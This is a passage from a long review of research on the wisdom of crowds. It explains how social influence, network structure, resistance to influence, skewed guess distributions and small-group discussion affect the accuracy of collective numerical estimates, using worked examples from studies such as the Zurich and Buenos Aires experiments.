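Lorenz and colleagues say in a footnote that the Zurich crowds' collective error fell slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the average, and that significance tests partly support this. But the groups that saw the average did worst on another measure, how far the truth moved towards the edge of the guesses.

The footnote attributes this to a few enormous guesses, which had inflated the average that students saw. For the 734-kilometre border with Italy, the first guesses had an arithmetic mean of 1,959 kilometres and a geometric mean of 338. Students who moved towards the average raised their guesses, and the geometric mean had started too low on all six questions.

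Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, modelled this by assuming that people combine the two numbers on a logarithmic scale:

new guess = (own guess)^(1 − w) × (number seen)^w.

Here w is the weight someone gives to the number they see, much like the social learning weight σ for choices. In the Zurich data, a typical w was 0.53. With the typical spread of first guesses, the arithmetic mean in the model is about 2.6 times the geometric mean. Students who saw the arithmetic mean should therefore have raised their group's geometric mean by about two thirds, for instance from 338 to 564 kilometres, and their estimates did shift upwards. Students who saw the full list seem to have responded to its geometric mean, and the centre of the group did not measurably move.

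The improvement therefore depended on the questions. If the geometric mean had started at the truth, the same feedback would have pushed it two thirds too high. *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2020) models people who drift towards the arithmetic mean but remain attached to their first opinion. (Schweitzer also co-wrote the 2011 study.) In this model, influence helps only if the initial collective error is large, and otherwise mostly does harm. In one example, the true value is 0.059, the geometric mean is 0.050 and the arithmetic mean is 0.075. As the guesses converge, the geometric mean rises past the truth, and if they converge completely, it ends up further from the truth than it started.

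In *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017) tested what groups do with good information by controlling how much of it people received. Participants in France and Japan estimated quantities they knew little about, many of them very large. Each in turn made a guess, saw the geometric mean of the last one or three answers, and then answered again. Without telling them, the researchers added virtual participants who always gave the true answer and made up 0, 20, 43 or 80 per cent of the sequence.

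Without virtual experts, the guesses drew closer together but the group's median did not significantly improve. As the share of experts rose, the median moved closer to the truth. Jayles and colleagues say that social influence improves "collective accuracy", but they define this as the median distance between individual guesses and the truth, so it measures individual accuracy. Their later paper, *Crowd control*, similarly summarises previous research as showing that seeing a single estimate chosen at random improves individual accuracy but not collective accuracy.

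We would expect this if people mostly average their numbers. Averaging brings individuals closer to the centre of the group, which usually makes their estimates more accurate. It moves the centre towards the truth only if better information comes in, better-informed people have more influence, or the feedback happens to be biased in a helpful direction, as it was in Zurich.

### Does agreement mislead an outsider?

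Rauhut and colleagues were most concerned about a decision-maker who consults a team of experts without realising how much they have influenced one another. The experts sound confident and their opinions still differ somewhat, so the decision-maker assumes that the truth lies between those opinions. Rauhut and colleagues call the result "collective tunnel vision".

Suppose twelve people make independent, unbiased guesses with a standard deviation of 40. Their mean has a standard error of 40/√12, or about 11.5. They then see each other's guesses and each move three quarters of the way towards the mean. The standard deviation falls to 10, and an outsider who treats the new guesses as independent calculates a standard error of 2.9. But the mean hasn't changed and its standard error is still about 11.5, so the outsider's margin of error is a quarter as wide as it should be.

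The danger is real in principle, but the Zurich experiment didn't measure how often it causes mistakes, because nobody in it had to make a decision based on a group's answers. Agreement can also be a good sign, since people tend to agree more on easy questions. *Utility and use of accuracy cues in social learning of crowd preferences* found that agreement was only slightly useful for deciding how far to revise one's own estimate towards other people's, and the result was of borderline statistical significance.

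An outsider can avoid the problem by collecting everyone's first answers before they talk, or by consulting several groups that haven't been in contact with each other. Averaging the consensus estimates of small groups has beaten large crowds of independent people in several settings, according to *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, although researchers still know little about when or why this works.

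### Should people who resist influence count for more?

An outsider who sees both the first and revised answers can also tell who changed their mind. This is useful if people who know more tend to change their answers less.

Suppose the truth is 1,000 and two people guess 900 and 10, so their geometric mean is 95. If both move the same fraction of the way towards each other on a logarithmic scale, the geometric mean stays at 95. If the first person keeps their answer and the second moves halfway, to 95, the geometric mean rises to 292. A group can therefore improve without any new information, as long as its less accurate members move more.

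Jayles and colleagues found such differences. The median weight people gave to the number they saw was 0.34. Some kept their own answer, some adopted the number they saw, and many settled in between. Others moved past that number or in the opposite direction. These habits were fairly stable. The researchers used the first 24 questions to identify the quarter of people who moved least and the quarter who came closest to adopting what they saw. On the remaining questions, the first group were about seven times as likely to keep their own answer as to adopt the other number, while the second group were less than twice as likely.

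People who kept their answers were the most accurate to begin with, and those who adopted the number they saw were among the least accurate. People also gave more weight to a number the further it was from their own, up to a difference of about two and a half orders of magnitude. Someone with a wild guess would therefore tend to move a long way, even without knowing it was wild. But without the virtual experts, these tendencies did not significantly improve the median. When experts made up more than 40 per cent of the sequence, people who adopted the number they saw ended up more accurate than those who kept their own answers.

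Madirolas and de Polavieja used people's resistance to social influence to get a better estimate from a group. They calculated each Zurich student's w from their first two answers. For example, someone who says 200, sees 800 and then says 400 has a w of 0.5. They then took the geometric mean of the first guesses of people with a low w, using several rules to decide whom to include.

| Question | True answer | Whole crowd | People who resisted influence, across versions of the method |
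|---|---|---|---|
| Length of Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 302 (−59%) | 422 to 780 (−42% to +6%) |
| Rapes registered in 2006 | 639 | 257 (−60%) | 624 (−2%) |
| Assaults registered in 2006 | 9,272 | 3,685 (−60%) | 3,881 to 7,699 (−58% to −17%) |
| Population density (per km²) | 184 | 115 (−38%) | 171 to 177 (−7% to −4%) |

The method found no distinct group of resisters on the other two questions, about murders and Zurich's new inhabitants. The crowd had done best on these two, so there was less bias to correct.

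The method works when resistance reflects knowledge. Madirolas and de Polavieja suggest that some students estimated the border as a straight line, which would be about 288 kilometres, while others had some idea of its winding shape. Those others would have little reason to move towards a number that didn't fit what they knew. The resisters were mostly different people on different questions, which suggests that they knew something about the topic and weren't just stubborn.

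Students' stated confidence could not substitute for resistance as a measure, because the two were only weakly related. Most students rated their confidence low, including most of those who then refused to change their estimates. People may be too unsure to claim expertise but still able to tell that another number is implausible.

The method would fail if the people who resist changing their estimates do so for other reasons, or if they share a confident misconception. It could also fail if people knew about it, because anyone who wanted more influence could refuse to change their estimate. It relies on only about 10 to 25 per cent of the crowd. As Pilgrim and Becker point out, even the most accurate member of a group may be less accurate than the average of its estimates, so concentrating influence on the best-informed people can make the result worse.

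The results in the table also call for caution. They come from one data set, and the crowd's estimates were too low on every question, so any rule that happened to favour higher guesses would have looked good. Such a bias could arise because people tend to keep a guess that is already close to the number they see, as Jayles and colleagues found. Some of the Zurich students saw an inflated average, so those who kept their guesses may have included people whose high guesses happened to be near it.

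Gürçay and colleagues provide some independent evidence that accurate people resist influence, though it is weaker than it first appears. On 12 of their 16 questions, the person with the best first answer in each group changed it less than the others did, and on every question the person with the worst answer changed it more. But they measured how far people moved, and someone with a very bad guess has further to go, so the same pattern would appear even if both people gave the group the same weight.

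## How does a network decide whose errors the group inherits?

When people average one another's estimates evenly, the estimates converge but the group's mean doesn't change. The mean moves when some people have more influence than others, and the group then takes on more of those people's errors. A simple model calculates each person's influence from who pays attention to whom.

### From attention to influence

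The statistician Morris DeGroot set out the standard model in 1974. Everyone starts with an estimate, and in each round they replace it with a weighted average of their own current estimate and the estimates they can see. Each weight represents how much attention the person pays to that estimate. A person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round.

Suppose Fay, Gus, Hana and Ivan are estimating a quantity whose true value is 100. Fay is at the centre of a star network, so the other three can see her estimate but not one another's. She gives half her attention to her own estimate and a sixth to each of theirs. The others each give half to their own and half to hers. Fay's first guess is 200, and the others' are 90, 100 and 110.

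| Round | Fay | Gus | Hana | Ivan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 200 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| 1 | 150 | 145 | 150 | 155 |
| 2 | 150 | 147.5 | 150 | 152.5 |
| 3 | 150 | 148.75 | 150 | 151.25 |

In round 1, Fay combines half of 200 with a sixth each of 90, 100 and 110 to get 150. Gus moves halfway from 90 to 200, to 145. Fay then stays at 150, and Gus and Ivan halve their distance from her every round.

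The group settles on 150, although the mean of the first guesses was 125. To see why, we need each person's share of influence, which is the weight that their first guess has in the final consensus. A person's share depends on how much attention they receive, including from themselves, and attention from someone influential counts for more. Write f for Fay's share, so that the other three have 1 − f between them. Everyone gives Fay half their attention, so

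f = ½f + ½(1 − f) = ½.

The other three split the remaining half equally, so each has a sixth. The consensus is half of 200 plus a sixth of each of 90, 100 and 110, which comes to 150. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive from other important pages, uses much the same calculation.

Influence centralisation, written ω, measures how far the final estimate depends on one member. It ranges from 0, when all members have equal shares of influence, to 1, when one member decides alone. In a star network, ω is the centre's share minus the share of any other member, which here is ½ − ⅙ = ⅓. The consensus therefore lies a third of the way from the group's original mean of 125 to Fay's estimate of 200.

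People in this model are naive. When Fay looks at Gus's estimate in the second round, half of it comes from her own first guess, but she treats the whole estimate as new evidence.

### When does a large crowd find the truth?

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) worked out when a large group of such naive people would still reach the right answer. They assumed that the first guesses are independent and that nobody tends to guess too high or too low. They proved that, as the group grows, its consensus converges on the truth if and only if the most influential person's share of influence shrinks to zero.

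Suppose everyone's first guess is typically off by 20, and a thousand people surround Fay instead of three. If she still gives half her attention to herself and splits the rest evenly among them, and they each give her half of theirs, her share of the consensus is still one half. Half of her error goes into the consensus however many people join, so the consensus is typically off by 10. If everyone had an equal share, it would typically be off by only 0.6.

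If ties run both ways and people divide their attention equally among their contacts, each person's share of the influence is proportional to their number of contacts. Only someone with an enormous number of contacts can then keep a large crowd from the truth. When people divide their attention unequally, it can be harder to see who has the influence. For example, everyone in a long queue might give 80 per cent of their attention to the person in front and 20 per cent to the person behind, while the person at the front gives the 80 per cent to herself. Nobody gets attention from more than two people, but each person has four times the influence of the one behind, so the person at the front has three quarters of the total.

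A small set of pundits can have the same effect as a single leader if everyone gives them some minimum amount of attention, even indirectly. Golub and Jackson also point out that we can't judge a group's accuracy by how quickly it agrees. If everyone adopts Fay's guess, they agree at once and inherit all of her error. People who give nearly all their attention to themselves and spread the rest evenly take a long time to agree, but they end up with equal influence on the final guess.

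The assumption that guesses are unbiased matters just as much as the condition on influence. With equal influence, the São Paulo students would still have settled on an estimate of the book's length that was 28 per cent too low.

### Stars and equal networks in an experiment

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested these predictions on 1,360 people recruited online, in groups of 40. Thirteen groups were stars, each with a randomly chosen person at the centre. In another thirteen, which I will call equal networks, everyone had four contacts. Eight control groups received no social information.

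Some groups estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the number of candies in a jar. Others estimated percentages, such as the percentage of people in a crowd who were wearing hats. Everyone answered each question three times and earned more for accurate answers. Before the second and third answers, people in the networks saw the average of their contacts' latest estimates.

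The table shows how far the group's mean was from the truth, in standard deviations of people's first answers. It splits the stars' results by whether the centre's first guess would pull the group towards the truth or away from it.

| | Error of the mean, first answers | Error of the mean, third answers |
|---|---|---|
| Control groups | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Equal networks | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Stars, centre pulling towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
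| Stars, centre pulling away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the equal networks, the group mean became about 10 per cent more accurate, improving in 12 of the 13 groups. Individuals improved more, and their average error fell by 23 per cent. In the control groups, individuals improved by only 3 per cent and the mean hardly changed, so practice doesn't explain the result.

Taken together, the star networks showed no reliable change in the accuracy of the mean. The effect in each group depended on the centre's first guess. Even a guess worse than the group's mean could help, as long as it pulled the mean in the right direction. For example, if the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a centre who says 120 pulls the mean towards the truth. The gap between the centre's guess and the group's mean had a correlation of 0.92 with the change in the mean.

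The spread of answers fell by 43 per cent in the equal networks and 42 per cent in the stars, but only one of the two kinds of group reliably became more accurate. This is good evidence that the loss of diversity did not determine accuracy.

The experiment shows that star networks make the group's result depend on the person at the centre, who in this case was placed there by chance. It doesn't show that they make crowds less accurate on average. How often a randomly chosen central person moves the group towards the right answer depends on how skewed the first guesses are, a relationship Almaatouq and colleagues have investigated.

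The person at the center of a star network may also have had more influence than they would in a similar group outside the laboratory. Participants didn't know which kind of network they were in, and the screen looked the same in both. Someone on the edge of a star saw one stranger's answer, while someone in an equal network saw the average of four. If people on the edge had known they were seeing only one person's answer, they might have given it less weight.

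The Zurich experiment also gave people equal access to one another's answers but found no significant improvement in the group's accuracy. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, a dissertation that includes the network experiment, Becker (2018) uses simulations to argue that the Zurich study had too little data to detect an improvement. This is plausible, since a 10 per cent improvement is fairly small and the study had only twelve groups of twelve.

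### Why did the equal networks improve?

If everyone has the same number of contacts and gives the same weight to their own estimate, they all have equal influence and the group's mean stays where it started. Equal numbers of contacts therefore don't by themselves make the mean more accurate. The mean improved because accurate people changed their estimates less.

People who revise their estimates less have more influence, because the weight they give their own estimate counts as much as weight from anyone else. In an equal network, the influence of a person who keeps a fraction k of their own estimate each round is proportional to 1/(1 − k). Someone who keeps 80 per cent therefore has two and a half times as much influence as someone who keeps 50 per cent.

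Suppose the four people from the first section, who guess 70, 90, 120 and 140 when the truth is 100, can all see each other's estimates. If each gives their own estimate half the weight every round and splits the rest equally among the others, they converge on the mean, 105. If the person who said 90 raises their own weight to 80 per cent and the others stay at half, that person has five elevenths of the influence and the group converges on 100.9. But if that person goes up to 95 per cent, they have too much influence, and the consensus is 94.6, slightly further from the truth than the original mean.

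In the experiment, people with larger errors changed their answers more, with a correlation of 0.41, partly because someone with a wild guess has further to move. To account for this, Becker, Brackbill and Centola compared people whose guesses were equally far from their contacts' average. The remaining correlation was 0.25, so accurate people did seem to give more weight to their own answers.

Equal networks where this tendency was stronger also improved more, with a correlation of 0.71. In the star networks, the relationship was weak and could have been due to chance, presumably because the centre's position mattered much more than anyone's firmness.

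*How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* (2022) gives a more general version of this result. Social influence improves a crowd's judgement if it gives more weight to more accurate people, and worsens it if it gives them less. In an equal network, the crowd improves if accurate people are less easily influenced. Pilgrim and Becker separate this effect from the effects of how concentrated influence is overall and whether people with average opinions have more of it.

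People who were accurate on one question were hardly any more likely to be accurate on another. The average correlation between a person's errors on different questions was 0.04 for the quantities and 0.03 for the percentages. An organiser therefore couldn't have chosen good centres for the star networks from people's earlier answers. As with the students in Zurich who resisted influence, firmness seems to have reflected knowledge of the particular question.

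The averaging model described most of what people did. In the first revision, 83.5 per cent of answers lay between the person's own estimate and their contacts' average, or matched one of them. Another 9 per cent moved away from that average and 7.5 per cent went past it. The model also assumes fixed weights, but among people whose revisions fitted it both times, the average weight on their own answer rose between the first revision and the second.

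### Searching for an answer is different

*Solving problems in social groups* (Bruggeman, 2017), a published comment on the experiment, relates it to group problem-solving more broadly. A central person may be more useful there than in estimating a number.

*The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022) reviews research on both estimation and problem solving. People solving a problem can usually see how well one another's solutions work and copy the better ones. Averaging two bad solutions doesn't help them, although averaging two bad estimates might. The main danger is that a fairly good solution spreads so quickly that everyone stops looking for a better one. Centola concludes that slower communication can help groups solve complex problems, while making networks less centralised is the most reliable way to improve estimates.

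But centralised networks can also help a group keep searching for solutions. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence* finds that people on the edge of such a network stay relatively independent, so they are less likely to get stuck on an early consensus. People at the centre learn from them and pass the correct answer on. This works only if ties run both ways, so a celebrity who follows nobody could not play this central role.

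Ties ran both ways in the experimental star networks too, but nobody could see which estimates were good. The person at the centre could therefore pass on their own guess or a mixture of everyone's, but could not pick out the best.

### Learning whom to follow

People who receive feedback can change whom they listen to. Suppose Gus, Hana and Ivan have seen Fay make large mistakes, so each gives her a sixth of their attention instead of half and keeps the rest for themselves. All four then have equal influence on the consensus, which falls from 150 to 125. If they give her only a twentieth, her share of the influence drops to one eleventh and the consensus is about 109. A diagram of who sees whom would not show these changes, because the network is still the same star.

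Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, used a large set of probability judgements made by real people to simulate communities whose members gradually gave more weight to others who had outperformed them. The communities learned to defer to better performers even when members relied only on their own experience, and they learned faster when members shared information about reputations.

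Feedback on earlier questions works only if past accuracy predicts future accuracy. In the network experiment it hardly did, so feedback would mostly have shifted influence towards people who had been lucky.

People can defer too much even to someone with a reliable track record. Suppose ten people make independent, unbiased guesses. One is an expert who is typically off by 10, while the other nine are typically off by 20.

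| Who has influence | Typical error of the group's answer |
|---|---|
| Only the expert | 10 |
| Everyone equally | 6.1 |
| The expert has 31%, each of the others 7.7% | 5.5 |

The last row gives the best possible shares, which are proportional to 1 divided by the square of each person's typical error. A group that correctly identifies its expert and follows only that person does considerably worse than one that ignores expertise. Feedback helps if people use it to adjust their weights, but may do harm if they use it to choose one person to follow.

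Online platforms control who sees whose answers, so they could also change the network itself. Burton et al. (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making*, developed algorithms that rewire a network while its members communicate. They tested the idea in simulations and an online experiment, which they present as a proof of concept.

### When should people hold firm?

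In *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025) model people whose first guesses are unbiased but differ in accuracy. Each person in turn chooses how much weight to give their own estimate, aiming only to make their own final answer as precise as possible. They still end up with the best estimate the group could have formed by cooperating.

Selfishness does no harm here because everyone keeps averaging until they agree, so anyone who makes their own final answer more precise does the same for everyone else. In the London map experiment, by contrast, people revised only once, and the group's average became less accurate when the prize depended on individual accuracy.

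However, the result requires people to choose the right level of self-confidence, and to do that they would need to know how their choice interacts with everyone else's accuracy and self-confidence. Being very firm is also sharply different from never changing an estimate at all. If one person never changes their estimate and the rest keep averaging, everyone eventually adopts that person's estimate, however bad it is.

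Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, drop the assumption that first guesses are unbiased. In their model, people stay partly attached to their first guesses and may never agree, so the group's answer is the average of their final estimates. If everyone errs in the same direction, the group's bias is smallest when the least biased people have all the influence. Golub and Jackson's condition suggests nearly the opposite, that influence should be spread out. When people share a bias, it may be better to concentrate influence on someone who has less of it, although relying on very few people leaves more random error in the answer.

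If people's biases point in different directions, the right mix of holding firm and yielding can cancel them out. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people say 70 and 110, for a mean of 90. If the second person holds firm and the first moves halfway, their answers become 90 and 110, and the mean is 100. If the first holds firm and the second moves halfway, the mean falls to 80. Tian and colleagues prove that adjusting people's firmness can produce any division of influence, provided that everyone can influence everyone else at least indirectly. But someone has to know the biases to choose the right division. Tian and colleagues suggest measuring them on similar questions with known answers, which again raises the question of whether past errors predict future ones.

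People may also move away from the opinions of those they dislike. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, represent this with negative weights. If the group can still reach a consensus, the conclusions are much the same as before. If it splits into two opposing camps, it will typically miss the truth, yet the random variation in its answer can still shrink, in which case both camps become more convinced of their positions without becoming more accurate.

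Negative influence can be useful, however, when people's errors are correlated. Suppose Ana is typically off by 10 and Bo by 30, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Bo tends to err in the same direction as Ana but by more, so if his estimate is higher than hers, hers is probably too high as well. The best combination is about 1.27 times Ana's estimate minus 0.27 times Bo's. If Ana says 110 and Bo says 130, this gives 104.6, which is below both estimates. The combination's typical error is 7.9, compared with 10 for Ana alone. An average with positive weights could not give 104.6, because it always lies between the two estimates.

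## Why does the same interaction help on one question and hurt on another?

When chance decides who is at the centre of a network, the effect of social influence on accuracy depends on how people's first guesses are distributed. Almaatouq and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement between experiments. Different questions produce different distributions of guesses, so the same pattern of influence can make a crowd more accurate on one question and less accurate on another.

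### When does a central person help?

Their model gives one person extra influence and treats everyone else equally:

group estimate = ω × the central person's estimate + (1 − ω) × the simple mean.

The simple mean includes the central person, so with ten people and ω = 1/3, the central person's first guess has 40 per cent of the total weight and each other person's guess has just under 7 per cent.

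| First estimates | Truth | Simple mean | Central people who would bring the group closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 150, 400, 2,000 | 100 | 318 | 8 of 10 |
| 60, 70, 80, 90, 95, 105, 110, 120, 130, 140 | 100 | 100 | 0 of 10 |
| 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 150, 400, 2,000 | 500 | 318 | 1 of 10 |

In the first row, two very high guesses pull the mean up to 318. If the person who guessed 90 is at the centre, the group's estimate is a third of 90 plus two thirds of 318, which is 242. That is still a poor answer, but better than 318. Having anyone else who guessed 150 or less at the centre would also help. In the second row, the mean is already exactly right, so the estimate gets worse whoever is at the centre.

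The third row has the same guesses as the first, but the truth is now above the mean. Most people guessed below the mean, so most would still pull it down. Only the person who said 400 would bring it closer to the truth. The person who said 2,000 would pull it up, but much too far, to 879.

A long tail of high guesses therefore favours a central person only when the mean is too high. Almaatouq and colleagues found the same thing in simulated groups of 50 with ω = 1/3. Centralised influence usually beat equal influence if people tended to overestimate or their guesses were widely spread, and usually did worse if people tended to underestimate and their guesses were close together.

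They also derived a minimum for the chance that a central person helps, and the first row of the table shows how the argument works. Suppose the threshold is 160, a little over 150, and the central person guesses less than that while somebody else guesses more than ten times as much, 1,600. That one guess lifts the mean of ten people above 160, so the central person must pull it down. The central person can't pull it past the true value of 100, because two thirds of a mean above 160 is already more than 100, so the group ends up closer. The chance that a central person helps is therefore at least the chance that both guesses occur. In a larger group, the extreme guess has to be more extreme, but more people might make it. For several heavy-tailed distributions, Almaatouq and colleagues found that this minimum stays well above zero in very large groups once the spread of guesses passes a critical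 level.

### More often closer, but no closer on average

Lopsided guesses alone are not a reason to put a random person in charge of a group. In the first row of the table, eight centres reduce the error and two increase it, one of them enormously. If all ten people are equally likely to be at the centre, the group's average error is 218, the same as without a centre, but the average squared error rises from 47,524 to 83,421.

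More generally, a centre picked by chance doesn't change the group's estimate on average but makes it more variable, which adds ω² times the diversity of the guesses to the expected squared error. By this measure, random centralisation is harmful whenever people disagree. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, an earlier version of the paper, that being closer more often is not the same as having a lower mean squared error. A small chance of answering 879 might be acceptable to an organisation that only needs to beat the simple mean most of the time, but probably not to one deciding how high to build a flood barrier.

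The model is more useful for explaining experiments, since many of them report how often groups improved.

### Does the pattern appear in real groups?

Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four published experiments, including the Zurich study by Lorenz and colleagues and Becker's 2017 network experiment. In total, 2,885 people in 99 groups produced 687 collective estimates across 54 tasks.

For each task, the measure R shows whether people's first guesses better fit a symmetric bell curve or a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of high values. R is 0 if the bell curve is certainly the better fit, 1 if the log-normal curve certainly is, and 0.5 if neither is better. Most tasks had an R above 0.5.

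The higher R was, the more likely groups were to improve after interacting. Groups that had interacted had lower error than groups that hadn't when R was above 0.5, and higher error when it was below 0.5.

This is good evidence that the effect of interaction depends on the question, but weaker evidence that centralisation is the reason. The main comparison was between 582 estimates from groups that interacted and 105 from groups that didn't. Almaatouq and colleagues counted all the interacting groups as centralised, on the grounds that some people are always more talkative, persuasive or stubborn than others. But interaction could also help on heavy-tailed questions because the people with the wildest guesses change them most. If the person who said 2,000 sees the other guesses and drops to 1,000, the mean falls from 318 to 218 without anybody dominating the group.

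R also doesn't depend on the true answer, so it is identical in the first and third rows of the table, where a central person has opposite effects. It can predict improvement only if heavy tails usually go with a mean that is too high, as they did for several of the Zurich questions. But an organiser can calculate R before anybody knows the answer. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that a group regularly answering the same kind of question could use its past guesses to decide how to organise itself.

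### Would a different average do the same job?

If a few enormous guesses are the problem, the obvious remedy is to stop using the arithmetic mean. In the first row of the table, the median is 105 and the geometric mean is 147, while even the best possible central person, who said 60, only gets the group to 232. Taking the median of the first guesses, without any interaction, would do far better than any of these groups. Almaatouq and colleagues accept that combining first estimates may sometimes be an appropriate solution that requires nothing extra.

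This is a serious objection to using influence to correct skew, but it doesn't settle which average to use. If the truth is 500, as in the third row, the median of 105 is much worse than the mean of 318. Such cases are fairly common because people tend to underestimate large numbers, and the high guesses that distort the mean can then partly offset everyone else's low ones. In a jar-estimation experiment reported in *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions* (2019), the mean and the median did about equally well, and the geometric mean was slightly worse in almost all cases.

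An organiser who knows which way people tend to err can do better than any of these. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds can improve guideline compliance of antibiotic prescribers* (2020) tested a rule of following the lower quartile of a group's answers, which makes sense if doctors tend to prescribe too much. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* (2014) argues that the shape of the distribution of judgements can help predict the mean's error. But these corrections need evidence from earlier questions, and they can go wrong when a new question differs from those.

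An average always falls within the range of the guesses it combines, so it can't correct a mistake that everyone has made. Somebody has to notice the mistake, and people are more likely to do that by talking than by looking at a list of numbers.

### The same starting point, a different mechanism

Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, argued that whether influence is good or bad for a crowd depends on where the crowd's estimates start. They simulated 100 people whose estimates drift towards the arithmetic mean, using much the same model as Mavrodiev and Schweitzer's 2020 study. They measured the error of the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale.

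| Geometric mean of first guesses | Effect of influence on the group's error |
|---|---|
| 59% below the truth | Reduces it at almost every strength |
| 10% below the truth | Reduces it when moderate, increases it when strong |
| 15% above the truth | Increases it at every strength |

The results differ because of where the geometric mean starts, since the drift pushes it up in every case, as it did in Zurich. Diversity can't explain the difference, because all three crowds started with the same diversity and lost it in much the same way.

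In both models, the first guesses determine whether interaction helps, but the guesses shift in opposite directions. Feedback pulls the geometric mean up in Mavrodiev and colleagues' model, while a central person usually pulls the arithmetic mean down in Almaatouq and colleagues' model. Both shifts could help on the same question, such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border, where the Zurich students' geometric mean was too low and their arithmetic mean was too high.

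Mavrodiev and colleagues say their conclusion applies only if people closer to the truth behave like everyone else. This is a strong restriction, since accurate people often change their guesses less.

### Is it better to talk or to exchange numbers?

Even when everyone in a discussion can speak to everyone else, some people speak more and some are more persuasive. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021) therefore argue in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* that discussion works like a centralised network. People who exchange only numbers can gain extra influence by refusing to change theirs, but they have few other ways to dominate.

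To predict when discussion will help, they use φ, the share of people whose first guess is on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. φ is 80 per cent in the first row of the table of ten guesses and 20 per cent in the third. If influence is too weak to move the mean far past the truth, φ is the chance that a randomly chosen central person improves the mean. Calculating φ, unlike R, requires knowing the answer.

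Becker and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 4,000 people, recruited online, to groups of 20. Half of the groups had three minutes to discuss a question in a chatroom. In the other half, people saw a list of their group's guesses and the average, and revised their own guesses several times. Each group answered one of ten questions, with ten groups per question in each format. The researchers chose the questions so that most people's guesses would be on the same side of the mean as the correct answer for some questions but not for others.

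Neither format had a clear effect overall. The mean improved in 54 per cent of the groups that talked and 45 per cent of those that exchanged numbers. But the effect of discussion depended heavily on the first guesses. When most of them were on the same side of the mean as the truth, 69 per cent of discussions improved the mean, compared with 40 per cent when most were on the other side. In the chat experiment of Gürçay and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 66 and 36 per cent. The majority's side made little difference in groups that exchanged numbers.

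This implies that discussion should work better for some questions and number exchange for others, but direct comparisons provide weaker evidence. In the new experiment, discussion probably did better when the majority was on the right side (p = 0.06), and the two formats did not clearly differ when it was on the wrong side (p = 0.82). The clear advantage for number exchange when the majority is on the wrong side comes from comparing older experiments, which used different questions and procedures.

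Groups were more likely to improve when the first estimate of the person who sent the most messages was on the same side of the mean as the true answer. But the most talkative person is more likely to be on that side when most of the group is, so this comparison alone can't show that the talker made the difference. Talkative people were hardly any more accurate than others, which would explain why their influence didn't reliably help. Becker and colleagues expected φ to matter more in groups where a few people did most of the talking. The results were in that direction but could easily have been due to chance, and the researchers say a proper test would need an impractically large sample.

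### Why four small groups can beat thousands of people

Discussion can help more when it takes place in several separate groups. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. The audience answered eight questions on paper, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Afterwards, everyone answered all eight again on their own.

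The main analysis used the 280 groups whose members all gave complete answers. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave 49 per cent less error than averaging the first guesses of all 1,400 members. But a single group's agreed answer was no better than the average of its five members' first guesses.

We can reconcile these two results by separating shared bias from random error. Navajas and colleagues found that discussion reduced bias. It also brought people within a group closer together but moved different groups further apart. Averaging several groups removes much of the random error that separates them, while the reduction in bias remains.

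| | Shared bias | Random error of one group | Typical error, one group | Typical error, four groups | Typical error, 280 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five first guesses | 30 | 20 | 36.1 | 31.6 | 30.0 |
| Answer agreed in discussion | 15 | 33 | 36.2 | 22.3 | 15.1 |

Each typical error is √(bias² + (random error)²/n), where n is the number of groups. One discussion doesn't improve accuracy here, but averaging four discussions gives a smaller error than averaging the first guesses of 1,400 people, because adding more first guesses can't reduce the error below their bias of 30.

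The groups have to be separate for this to work. Navajas and colleagues found that people's final individual answers were also more useful when they came from different groups. Samples of one person per group had 26 per cent less error on average than samples of the same size made up of whole groups.

Answering a second time doesn't explain the improvement, because the crowd's error fell by less than 3 per cent on the four questions that nobody discussed. But people had an extra minute to think about the discussed questions, which may explain some of the benefit.

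To test whether the groups were simply using a better average, Navajas and colleagues compared the groups' agreed answers with those that seven rules would have produced, including taking the median, ignoring extreme guesses and following the most confident member. The agreed answers were more accurate than those from any of the rules. This only partly answers the objection about medians, because the test applied each rule within groups of five and then averaged the results. Taking one median over the whole crowd may do better.

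Small groups seem to play down extreme guesses. *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean* (2018) found that groups gave outliers less weight than the arithmetic mean does, without ignoring them. Part of the benefit of discussion may therefore come from a rough correction for skew, which an organiser could calculate without any discussion.

### Breaking the problem into parts

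When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 students and asked them how they had reached agreement, most said they had shared arguments and reasoned together. People may not accurately describe how they reached agreement, so a follow-up, *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, recorded what groups wrote to each other in online chatrooms.

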